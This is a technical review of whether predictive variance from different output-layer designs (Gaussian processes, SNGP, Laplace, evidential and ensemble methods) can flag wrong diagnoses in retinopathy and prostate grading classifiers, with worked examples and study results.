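# Predictive variance as a warning of error in medical image classifiers

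## The claim that variance marks untrustworthy predictions

Some medical image classifiers output a predictive variance along with a diagnosis. It measures how widely the model spreads its prediction for one image over the possible labels, grades or scores. Many researchers propose using high variance as a warning that a doctor should distrust the diagnosis and read the image personally.

Researchers often try the idea on diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. A deep network (a many-layered program that learns from labelled images) grades a photograph of the back of a patient's eye, and the clinic can either act on that grade or have a doctor look first. Machine-learning researchers call it referral when a case goes to a doctor because the model's prediction looks doubtful. Eye doctors instead call retinopathy "referable" when it is bad enough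 to need a specialist, so a photograph can show referable disease even when the model's prediction doesn't look doubtful.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) describes such a system. It first computes a confidence score for each prediction, then compares the score with a threshold and either accepts the prediction or refers the case. Variance can serve as that score if high variance is treated as low confidence.

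*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that in screening, a missed case of sight-threatening retinopathy can mean irreversible harm, while a false alarm leads only to a follow-up examination. A warning can help with missed cases only if it appears when the model is wrong. Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) point out in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, that an uncertain prediction can prompt a second read, more imaging or a confirmatory test, whereas a confidently wrong one may give no sign that anything needs checking.

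### Retinopathy grades and Gleason scores

The lesions of retinopathy are microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), haemorrhages, hard exudates and cotton-wool spots. According to *HierarchiRetina* (2026), human graders typically first decide whether the photograph shows any retinopathy. They then look for the lesions that define the grade, and either assign a severity or refer an image they cannot read. The international scale has five grades: 0 (no retinopathy), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) and 4 (proliferative, the most advanced stage). Grades 2 and above count as referable.

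The second running example is prostate cancer. A pathologist examines biopsy tissue and numbers each pattern of cancer cells from 1 to 5. The Gleason score is the sum of the numbers for the two most dominant patterns. According to *Medical Image Grading with Deep Quantum Ordinal Regression* (Toledo-Cortés, Useche and colleagues, 2022), the score runs from 2 to 10 in principle, but specialists use only 6 to 10. Many automatic systems reduce it further, to low risk (6 or 7) or high risk (8 to 10).

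Both scales are ordered, so variance depends on how far apart the likely values are. A model that splits its probability evenly between retinopathy grades 1 and 2 has lower variance than one that splits it evenly between grades 0 and 4.

### From image to variance

A network of this kind first turns an image into a list of numbers, called the feature vector, and then makes a prediction from that list. In *Hybrid Deep Learning Gaussian Process for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification* (Toledo-Cortés, De La Pava and colleagues, 2020), each retinal photograph is resized to 299 by 299 pixels, and a standard image network turns it into 2,048 numbers. The last stage, the output layer, predicts from these numbers alone, so if two quite different eyes produce nearly the same numbers, no output layer can distinguish them.

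The output layer of an ordinary classifier computes one raw score per class and then applies a function called softmax. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. With two classes, a lead of 2 in raw score becomes a probability of 88%, and a lead of 4 becomes 98%. The maximum softmax probability is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it picks. It needs no extra computation, so it is the natural baseline for any more complex measure of confidence.

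It is also a poor thing to take at face value. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Results like this are a large part of why people went looking for other signals, variance among them. (The same paper found that wrong predictions nonetheless tend to have lower maximum softmax probabilities than right ones, so a number can be misleading as a probability and still useful for sorting.)

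The 2020 retinal system replaces the usual output layer with a Gaussian process layer, which predicts by similarity to training images. The layer outputs a normal distribution over a continuous grade. The mean is the predicted grade, which counts as referable above 1.5, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is the stated uncertainty. Suppose the layer predicts 1.2 for a photograph. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the distribution gives about a 7% chance of a grade above 1.5. If it is 1.0, the chance is 38%. The clinic gets the verdict "not referable" in both cases, and only the variance shows that the second verdict is much less certain.

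Models differ in how they compute variance. The 2022 system gives each of the five grades a probability, and its variance is the spread of those probabilities along the scale. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. A deep ensemble measures how much the outputs vary across several separately trained networks. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 22 studies and found that Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles were the most common methods, with variance or entropy (another measure of spread, which ignores the order of the grades) as the usual summary. These quantities are all called uncertainty, but they do not necessarily rise on the same images.

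### What the uncertainty is about

A prediction can be uncertain because of the image or because of the model. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, remains no matter how much the model is trained. In a blurred photograph, a small dark dot may be a microaneurysm or a speck of dust, and training on another hundred thousand photographs will not make it possible to tell which. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from too little relevant training data. A network that has never been trained on pictures from a certain make of camera may misclassify them for that reason alone, and adding a few hundred examples might fix the problem.

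*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the usual split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model and the features it uses. For example, an ambiguity that seems inherent in one photograph of an eye may disappear when the model is given a second. The distinction is still useful here because both kinds of uncertainty can lead to wrong predictions. A variance that responds only to unfamiliar images will miss errors on familiar but ambiguous ones, and a variance that responds only to ambiguity will miss errors on clear but unfamiliar ones.

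The phrase "hard case" is also ambiguous. Hendrycks and Gimpel write that a medical model "should flag difficult examples for human intervention", which could mean examples the network tends to get wrong or examples doctors disagree about. Pathologists often disagree about Gleason scores, as Toledo-Cortés, Useche and González (2021) observe in *Prostate Tissue Grading with Deep Quantum Measurement Ordinal Regression*. Retinal grading varies between observers too, according to *Dual-SwinOrd*, a paper on automatic grading. But a case can be hard in one sense and not the other. A network might misread a grade 4 that is obvious to every ophthalmologist because it wasn't trained on images from that camera. It might also match the recorded label on a slide that pathologists would argue about at length.

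A doctor will probably fix the error in a referred case that is hard only for the network, but referral may replace one uncertain reading with another if doctors also find the case hard.

### A version of the claim that a test can refute

The claim that high variance means a prediction is untrustworthy is too vague to test. A more precise version is that a model's high-variance predictions are wrong more often than its low-variance ones, by enough to act on.

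The comparison has to stay within one model, because a variance of 0.5 from a Gaussian process layer may not be comparable to 0.5 from a deep ensemble. It also has to be between incorrect and correct predictions, not between diseased and healthy eyes. If the variance were high on every diseased eye, including those the model graded correctly, it would mostly indicate disease rather than error.

Most of the difficulty lies in the phrase "by enough to act on." Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 photographs, and a clinic has time for a doctor to read 200 of them. Choosing the 200 at random would catch about 20 errors. If the 200 with the highest variance contain 60 errors, the error rate among the other 800 falls from 10% to 5%, and the doctor's time is well spent. If they contain 25, errors still tend to have higher variance, but the error rate among the other 800 falls only to about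 9.4%. A large enough study could find this smaller effect statistically significant even though it would be of little use to a clinic.

Two measures make this precise. Take six images with the following variances:

| Variance | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | wrong |
| 0.7 | right |
| 0.6 | wrong |
| 0.3 | right |
| 0.2 | right |
| 0.1 | right |

The first measure, error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher variance than a randomly chosen right one. Two wrong and four right predictions make eight wrong-right pairs. The wrong prediction with variance 0.9 is above all four right ones, and the wrong one with variance 0.6 is above all but the right one at 0.7. The wrong prediction has the higher variance in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. A score that ranks predictions no better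 than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the variances, so multiplying all six by ten leaves it unchanged. Error detection therefore differs from calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies (about 80% of all predictions made with 80% confidence should be right). Bernhardt and colleagues stress that a badly calibrated model can rank its errors just as well as a well calibrated one, because rescaling the scores only changes the threshold.

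The second measure follows the referral process itself. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, define coverage as the share of cases on which the model makes a prediction instead of rejecting the case, and selective risk as the error rate among those it keeps. The risk–coverage curve plots one against the other as the clinic refers more and more cases, starting with the most uncertain. For the six images it looks like this:

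| Cases referred | Coverage | Errors among cases kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| 1 | 83% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 0 of 3 | 0% |

Referring the top two cases lowers the error rate from 33% to 25%. Referring only the top one would lower it further, to 20%, because the second referral removes a correct prediction and leaves the error at 0.6 in place. That error is a silent failure, meaning a wrong prediction that the uncertainty score does not flag. A threshold that refers three cases would send the same image to a doctor, so whether a failure is silent depends partly on how much reading time the clinic has.

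The area under the curve, AURC, is roughly the error rate averaged over every level of coverage, so lower is better. In the example, the average over the six possible steps is 13%. It would have been 9% if the two errors had had the highest variances, and about 33% if the variances had been random. AURC also falls when the model makes fewer mistakes, whereas AUROC does not take the number of mistakes into account. This difference explains some of the disagreements over how to test the claim.

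Neither measure requires a variance. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for instance, computes its risk–coverage curves from the highest class probability after calibration. One can therefore compare variance with maximum softmax probability on the same images to see which better separates wrong predictions from correct ones.

### Three positions

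The most favourable view is that variance marks errors well enough to guide referral. Toledo-Cortés and colleagues take this view in all three of their papers on retinal and prostate images. *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2026) similarly presents its uncertainty estimates as meaningful for safety-critical decisions.

Others accept that uncertainty scores find some errors but doubt that the more elaborate scores improve much on the predicted probability. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none consistently beat the maximum softmax probability. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues found something similar in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), a large study of image classification in which a simple softmax score performed best overall.

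In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested confidence scores, several of them built on Monte Carlo dropout, on images that differed from the training images. The differences included images from a new hospital and unfamiliar subtypes of disease. No score reliably prevented silent failures, which are errors that the score does not flag. Some malignant skin lesions had feature vectors deep among those of the benign ones, and the classifier called them benign with high confidence.

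## How an output layer produces a variance

The formula an output layer uses to compute variance determines whether a malignant lesion with benign-looking features can have a high variance. These formulas differ so much that the same image can have nearly the highest possible variance under one and almost none under another.

### Gaussian process layers

A Gaussian process layer starts from a kernel, a function that turns the distance between two feature vectors into a similarity. For their retinal photographs, Toledo-Cortés and colleagues used the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

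similarity = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the two vectors, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls as d increases. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1. At a distance of one length scale the similarity is 0.61, and at three it is 0.01.

The layer treats the grade as an unknown smooth function of the feature vector. Without any training images, the value of that function at a new image x has variance k(x,x), called the kernel variance. Training images reduce it:

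variance = k(x,x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

In the second term, k lists the similarities between x and each training image, K is the table of similarities among the training images, and I is the identity matrix. The noise σ² measures how much recorded grades scatter around the function. The second term is large when x closely resembles training images, so the variance is low near them and rises to k(x,x) far from them.

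With a kernel variance of 1, a length scale of 1 and a noise of 0.1, the formula gives:

| Training images | Distance to the new image | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.09 |
| One | 1 | 0.67 |
| One | 3 | about 1 |
| Two, at the same point | 0 | 0.05 |

The last row holds whatever grades the two training images have. Suppose one is a grade 0 and the other a grade 4. A person would conclude that eyes with these features could be almost anything, yet the second image lowers the variance from 0.09 to 0.05. The training grades simply don't appear in the formula. They appear in the predicted grade, which is kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, where y lists them. In this example the prediction is 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.22, although neither of the two identical-looking eyes has a grade anywhere near 2. (Some software adds σ² to the variance, to describe a new recorded grade instead of the underlying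 function. That adds the same amount to every image and leaves their order unchanged.)

The grades affect the variance indirectly, because the layer's kernel and noise settings are chosen to fit them. If contradictory grades are common in the training set, the fitted noise goes up. With a noise of 1 instead of 0.1, the variance in the first row would be 0.50. But the same noise value applies to every image, so a higher value raises the variance of clear photographs as well as ambiguous ones.

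The variance also depends on how the network learned its features. Toledo-Cortés and colleagues first trained their network to decide whether disease was referable, then removed its top layers and fitted the Gaussian process to the five grades. Distance in that feature space mostly reflects differences that helped with the original yes/no decision. A strange colour cast that was irrelevant to that decision might hardly change the feature vector, and so hardly change the variance.

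### Spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes

The exact formula becomes impractical with many images because K has a row and a column for each one. Toledo-Cortés and colleagues list 56,827 training photographs, which would give K more than three billion entries. They left classification out of their study on the grounds that class probabilities no longer follow a normal distribution.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, address both problems with the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). They start from a weakness of the ordinary classifier. Its confidence depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between classes, so an image unlike anything in the training set can get a probability close to 100% if it lies very far from that boundary.

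SNGP replaces the table K with random Fourier features. The layer multiplies the feature vector h by a fixed random matrix W, adds fixed random offsets b, and takes cosines:

φ = √(2/D) · cos(b − Wh)

D is the number of cosines in the list φ. The dot product of two such lists approximates the RBF similarity, so a plain linear layer on φ behaves much like a Gaussian process. The matrix to invert is now D by D, regardless of the number of training images. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, uses 1,024 cosines.

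For a yes/no diagnosis, with a prior variance of 1 on each weight, the raw score has

variance = φᵀ(I + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹φ

where the sum runs over the training images and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to image i. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) has an odd consequence. Put 100 training images at one point. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5, the variance there is 0.04, and if it gives each of them 0.99, the variance is 0.50. Ambiguous training images therefore lower the variance of the raw score more than clear ones do. In this design the ambiguity shows up in the probability, which stays near 50%, and not in the variance. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) writes the version for several classes without these factors and with the same variance for every class, so that neither the labels nor the predictions have any direct effect on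 it.

#### Keeping distances between features

A layer that measures distance between feature vectors is useful only if unfamiliar images have feature vectors far from those of the training images. Networks often map quite different images to nearly the same feature vector, a problem called feature collapse. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Liu and colleagues found that a Gaussian process layer on its own still assigned high confidence to points away from the training data, because the network had mapped those points close to familiar ones.

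Their remedy is to keep the distance between two feature vectors within a lower and an upper multiple of the distance between the two images. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps tiny changes in the image from causing large changes in the features. Many image networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. If the correction never changes by more than a fraction α of the change in the input, the block multiplies any distance by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. Spectral normalisation limits α by scaling down the weights of any layer that stretches its input too much.

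Even with this guarantee, two images could end up about 1,000 times closer together than they began if the network has ten blocks and α = 0.5. The proof also assumes that the feature vector has as many numbers as the image, but the retinal network reduces the roughly 268,000 values in a 299 by 299 pixel colour photograph to 2,048. Liu and colleagues say that strictly preserving distances is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, because it would stop the network from learning much, and they recommend a looser limit. *probly* sets the limit on the weights at 6, and the proof no longer rules out collapse once α exceeds 1.

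The choice of which distance to preserve also matters. Measured pixel by pixel, two photographs of the same eye in different lighting may be further apart than photographs of a healthy eye and a mildly diseased one, because a change in lighting affects every pixel while a microaneurysm covers only a handful.

#### From variance to a lower probability

SNGP has a normal distribution over the raw score, and the clinic needs a probability. By default, as Gillis and Trappenberg explain, the method divides the raw score by a number that grows with its variance v. For a yes/no diagnosis the usual approximation is

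adjusted score = raw score / √(1 + πv/8)

A raw score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98%. The reported probability falls to 97% with a variance of 1 and to 86% with a variance of 10. The adjustment cannot move the probability past 50%, so the predicted class stays the same.

If the kernel variance is 1, then v can't exceed 1 and the adjustment is always this small. Most of the loss of confidence on a distant image must then come from the raw score, which falls towards zero as the similarities decrease. Instead of using the formula, *probly* draws 100 samples from the Gaussian process for each prediction.

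Papers that use SNGP don't necessarily use its variance as the warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (Meleti and Nirschl, 2026) applies the method to pathology images and uses the maximum softmax probability as its measure of uncertainty. That probability depends on both the raw score and any adjustment the variance makes to it.

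A closely related method, DUE, keeps the spectral normalisation but replaces the random cosines with a small set of representative points, according to the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023).

### Uncertainty in the last layer's weights

Other methods keep the ordinary linear output layer and estimate how precisely the training data determine its weights. The Laplace approximation, described in *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021), does this for an already trained network. Training finds the weights with the lowest loss. The curvature of the loss at those weights, a matrix called the Hessian, measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights change. The method then places a normal distribution around the trained weights, with the inverse of the Hessian as its covariance. A weight that could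 change a lot without making the fit much worse therefore gets a high variance.

The full Hessian has one row and one column per weight, which is too many for a network with millions of weights, so practitioners often apply the method only to the last layer. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), the last layer's weights have a normal distribution and every earlier weight has a single fixed value. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) gives the covariance as Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹, where H is the curvature due to the data and λ is the strength of the prior. The variance of a raw score is then φᵀΣφ, where φ now stands for the network's ordinary feature vector.

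This formula doesn't measure distance in the way that a Gaussian process layer does. Suppose a network produces just two features, all ten of its training images have the features (1, 0), the prior variance is 1 and the noise is 0.1:

| Features of the new image | Variance |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 |
| (2, 0) | 0.04 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| (0, 0) | 0 |

The variance is high, as it should be, for an image that activates the feature missing from the training set. But the images at (2, 0) and (0, 0) are equally far from the training images, and the variance is 0.04 at (2, 0) and zero at (0, 0). An image that activates none of the learned features would have no variance, apart from any due to a constant term in the layer. Some images unlike any in the training set may well activate none of these features.

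Variational Bayesian last layers learn the covariance during training. In the version for a continuous grade by Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, the prediction has

variance = φᵀSφ + σ²

where S is the covariance of the last layer's weights and σ² is again a noise level common to all images. The training objective includes a penalty of φᵀSφ / 2σ² for each training image, which drives the variance down along every direction that the training features occupy. A second penalty pulls S back towards its starting value. Its weight shrinks as the number of training images grows, so S stays large only in directions where few training images have anything to say about it.

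*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) criticises the approach for capturing uncertainty only in the final linear step, and states that it can't predict uncertainty properly where data are sparse. Gillis and Trappenberg similarly object that last-layer Laplace ignores uncertainty in the features. If the earlier layers never learned to detect new blood vessels on the retina, because few training images had any, then the features of an eye with proliferative disease may match those of a milder case. Uncertainty about how to weigh those features won't reveal that the blood-vessel feature is missing. Harrison and colleagues offer an extension that also puts a distribution on the earlier weights, but it requires sampling them.

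Medical systems restrict uncertain weights to the last layer because this takes little computation. In *BMDS-Net*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2026) use this method to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. They trained the ordinary network for 150 epochs (passes through the training data), then replaced its last layer with one that has uncertain weights and trained for 30 more.

### Learned variance heads

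A network can also output a variance directly, as a second prediction alongside the grade. Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2019), in *DR|GRADUATE*, built such a system for retinopathy. It scores each patch of the photograph for lesions and takes the highest score, ŷ, as a first estimate of the grade. A separate part of the output layer, the variance head, computes σ² from the same features. The system then gives each grade c from 0 to 4 a probability in proportion to

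exp(−(c − ŷ)² / 2σ²)

so that the probabilities form a bell curve around ŷ, and σ² sets its width.

No one tells the network which images deserve a wide curve. It learns this from the loss:

loss = −α · log(probability of the recorded grade) + (1 − α) · σ²

The weighting factor α lies between 0 and 1. Take an image with ŷ = 1. The first part of the loss, before the weighting, is:

| Recorded grade | Narrow curve (σ² = 0.25) | Wide curve (σ² = 2) |
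|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 8.24 | 2.11 |

A wide curve raises the first part of the loss slightly when the prediction is right and lowers it a lot when the prediction is two grades off. If the recorded grade is 3 for more than about one in eight images that look like this, and 1 for the rest, the wide curve gives the lower average. The second part of the loss raises that threshold. Without it, the network could learn to give all grades nearly equal probabilities on every image.

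This design has the most direct link to error of any, since σ² grows on the kinds of image that the network gets wrong during training. Blurred photographs, grades on which doctors disagree and lesions that the network handles badly can all raise σ², so a high value doesn't identify the cause.

The variance head is limited because it learns only from training images. On a photograph from an unfamiliar camera, σ² is an extrapolation, and the loss does not force it to be large. If the network has memorised its training set, it makes almost no errors there for the head to learn from.

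A simpler variance head outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for a continuous grade y, with the loss ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ². For any one image, this loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a high predicted variance shrinks the correction an image makes to the mean during training. The network can therefore assign a high variance to images it fits badly at first and then improve little on them.

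In DR|GRADUATE, σ² differs from the variance of the probability distribution over the five grades, because the curve is cut off at both ends of the scale. With ŷ = 0 and σ² = 2, that distribution has a variance of only 0.83, so the difference matters when comparing variances.

### A distribution over grades

Once a model gives each grade a probability, the variance follows from the ordinary definition. Multiply the squared distance of each grade from the mean by its probability, and add up the results. Compare two predictions:

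| Prediction | Mean | Highest probability | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on grade 1, half on grade 2 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Half on grade 0, half on grade 3 | 1.5 | 50% | 2.25 |

The variance is nine times higher in the second row, while the mean, highest probability and entropy don't distinguish the two rows. A doctor would probably want to know about the second case first, because the choice is between a healthy eye and severe disease.

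The prostate system of Toledo-Cortés and colleagues produces its probabilities by density-matrix regression, a method that borrows from quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer. It cuts a slide into patches and turns each patch into 2,048 features, then into 1,024 random cosines like those of SNGP. The density matrix compactly records which features occur together with which grades. For a new patch, the layer computes how strongly the patch matches the record for each grade, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one.

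That division removes the information about distance. In the simplest version of the method, which records every training image separately, the probability of a grade is proportional to the summed squares of the similarities to training images with that grade. Place one training image of grade 1 at position 0 on a line and one of grade 2 at position 1, and use the same kernel settings as before:

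| Position of the new image | Gaussian process variance | Variance of the grade distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, midway between the two | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 3, far from both | 0.98 | 0.007 |

The two variances rank the images in opposite order. An image far from both training images has a tiny similarity to each, but its similarity to the grade 2 image is still much larger than its similarity to the grade 1 image. Dividing each similarity by their total therefore assigns 99% of the probability to grade 2. The trained system also divides by the total, but it compresses its record into 32 components, so it will follow this pattern less exactly.

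The loss for density-matrix regression also includes the variance:

loss = (recorded grade − mean)² + α · variance

Toledo-Cortés and colleagues set α to 0.4. The squared-error term does not depend on the variance and the variance term favours a low one, so neither rewards a variance that matches the real spread of the labels. Suppose that half of a group of identical-looking patches have grade 0 and half have grade 3 (retinal numbering, for simplicity). The accurate prediction puts half the probability on each grade and has a variance of 2.25. A prediction split equally between grades 1 and 2 has the same mean and so the same squared error, but its variance term is 0.1 instead of 0.9. The loss is lower for this second prediction, even though it understates the disagreement. Any high variance from this model must therefore come from the way it stores and compares features, in spite of the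 loss.

### Evidential outputs

Softmax probabilities express how the classes compare with each other and not how much evidence lies behind the comparison, as Sibhai, Alkhateeb and Ahmed (2026) argue in *MedFormer-UR*, a classifier for several types of medical image. An evidential output layer tries to report both. It produces a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, adds 1 to each amount, and treats the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The expected probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum S of all the parameters. In MedFormer-UR the uncertainty is the number of classes divided by S. For two classes:

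| Evidence | Expected probabilities | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50% and 50% | 1.0 |
| 9 and 9 | 50% and 50% | 0.1 |
| 18 and 0 | 95% and 5% | 0.1 |

In principle, the first row describes an unfamiliar image and the second a familiar but ambiguous one. Whether a trained network's outputs reflect this difference depends on its loss function.

*Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* splits the retinopathy scale into four yes/no questions (is the grade above 0, above 1, and so on) and collects evidence for and against each. Its loss has one term for the fit between the expected probabilities and the recorded grades, and another that penalises evidence. The penalty starts at zero and grows during the early epochs. On clear training images, the network has to produce a lot of evidence to bring the expected probability close to 100%.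 On images whose labels split evenly, the expected probability should be 50%, which zero evidence already gives without any penalty. With a loss of this form, thousands of ambiguous training images can therefore lead to the same high uncertainty as no training images. This may not matter for referral, since both kinds of image deserve a second look, but the number doesn't isolate model uncertainty, despite its name.

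This loss also does not ensure that the evidence is small for images far from the training set. Gillis and Trappenberg list overconfidence on such images as a known weakness of the basic design. One remedy is to train the network on unsuitable images too, but this helps only if they resemble the unsuitable images encountered in practice. Another is to estimate the density of training images in each region of feature space and make the evidence depend on it. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) takes the second approach and proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting uncertainty depends on distance from the training data.

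### Variance between repeated predictions

Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and test-time augmentation don't require a special output layer. Test-time augmentation feeds a single network flipped, cropped, brightened or otherwise altered copies of the photograph and measures the spread of its predictions.

The variation comes from a different source in each method. Networks in an ensemble start from different random weights and tend to reach different solutions, whereas dropout varies the network around a single solution. Raising the dropout rate can also increase the variance without any change in the training data. Test-time augmentation measures how sensitive the prediction is to image changes that shouldn't matter. None of these methods can flag a mistake that every pass repeats. Liu and colleagues note that an ensemble's average is confidently wrong if all its members are.

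A spread between passes is only part of the total variance. The law of total variance splits the total in two:

total variance = average variance within a pass + variance of the means between passes

Gillis and Trappenberg identify the first part with data uncertainty and the second with model uncertainty. For a yes/no label, a pass that gives probability p to "yes" has variance p(1 − p). Take ten passes over one photograph:

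| Probabilities of "yes" | Within passes | Between passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Five at 0.1, five at 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

In the first row, every pass gives a probability near 50%, as might happen with a dark dot that could be a speck of dust. In the second row, each pass clearly favors one label, but half the passes favor "yes" and half favor "no". The total variance is the same in both rows because, for a yes/no label, it always equals m(1 − m), where m is the average probability. Ranking images by total variance is therefore the same as ranking them by how close the average probability is to 50%. Only the variance between passes can add information beyond that ranking. In papers on yes/no classifiers, "the variance" may refer to either the total variance or the variance between passes.

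The same law applies when a system averages over parts of an image. Toledo-Cortés and colleagues can grade a whole prostate slide by averaging the probabilities predicted for its patches. If half the patches are clearly Gleason 6 and half are clearly Gleason 10, the slide has a variance of 4, all of it between patches. This variance would indicate mixed tissue, even though the model was certain about every patch.

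### What each design responds to

| Design | Distance from the training data | Ambiguity | Disagreement between passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process layer | Yes, as measured between feature vectors | Only through a noise level common to all images | No |
| SNGP | Yes, if the features preserve distances | In the probability, not in the variance | No, unless it samples the output layer |
| Last-layer Laplace, variational last layer | Partly: rises for large features and for unused directions | Through a common noise level when grades are continuous; otherwise mainly in the probability | Only within the last layer, if sampled |
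| Learned variance head | Not by design | Yes, along with other causes of error in training | No |
| Density-matrix regression | No, and the variance can fall with distance | Yes, though the loss pushes the variance down | Between patches of a slide |
| Evidential output | Only with a density term or training on unsuitable images | Yes, under a loss that penalises evidence | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensemble | Often, but without a guarantee | In the part within passes | Yes |
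| Test-time augmentation | Not by design | Partly, when small changes to the image tip the prediction | Yes, between altered copies |

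## The case for variance as a warning of error

The argument for using variance as a warning is that networks make many of their mistakes on unfamiliar or ambiguous images. If variance is high on both kinds, a doctor who reads the high-variance cases will find more mistakes than one who reads the same number of cases chosen at random.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Building Trust in Deep Learning System towards Automated Disease Detection*, explain why a clinic might want an uncertainty score. Laboratories understand every step of an ordinary diagnostic test, from the chemical reaction to the final reading, so they can write protocols to control whatever interferes with it. No one can write equivalent protocols for a deep network. It might fail because of a different camera, a poorly taken photograph or a rare form of the disease, and allowing only familiar cameras and patients wouldn't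 exclude every cause. An uncertainty score could mark an individual photograph as doubtful even if no one knew in advance what was wrong with it.

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, compare this to medical practice, where a junior doctor who is unsure about a case asks a more experienced colleague. They also point out that the score needs no extra labels. They cite an earlier estimate that about 10% of the photographs in their main collection are ungradable by UK standards. Training a separate filter for such photographs would require labelled examples of them, whereas the uncertainty score came from a network trained only on disease grades.

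Whether variance is high on a network's mistakes has to be tested empirically. Most of the studies that made the case date from 2017 to 2023, and a few more tests date from 2025 and 2026.

### Referral by dropout variance

Leibig and colleagues trained one network to detect any retinopathy (grade 1 or above) and another to detect moderate or worse retinopathy (grade 2 or above). Their photographs came from the public EyePACS collection, which has 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing. They ran each test photograph through each network 100 times with dropout switched on. They used the mean of the 100 probabilities for the diagnosis and the standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty.

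In one of their examples, the network's predictions for a photograph had a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and the network correctly classified it as healthy. In another, the mean was 0.68 and the standard deviation was 0.27, and the network wrongly classified the photograph as diseased.

They then simulated referral by removing the most uncertain photographs and measuring performance on the rest. For any retinopathy, accuracy was about 87% on the whole test set and at least 90% after they removed the most uncertain 20%. By these rounded figures, the removed fifth contained nearly 40% of all errors, about twice as many as a random fifth would, but the network had still been right about roughly three quarters of the photographs it would have sent to a doctor.

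The gains also appeared on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs that the networks had never been trained on:

| Test collection | Disease to detect | AUC, all cases | AUC, 10% referred | AUC, 20% referred | AUC, 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | Any retinopathy | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| EyePACS | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Any retinopathy | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
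| Messidor | Moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

The AUC in this table is the chance that, among the cases the clinic keeps, a random diseased eye gets a higher predicted probability of disease than a random healthy one. It is different from the error-detection AUROC.

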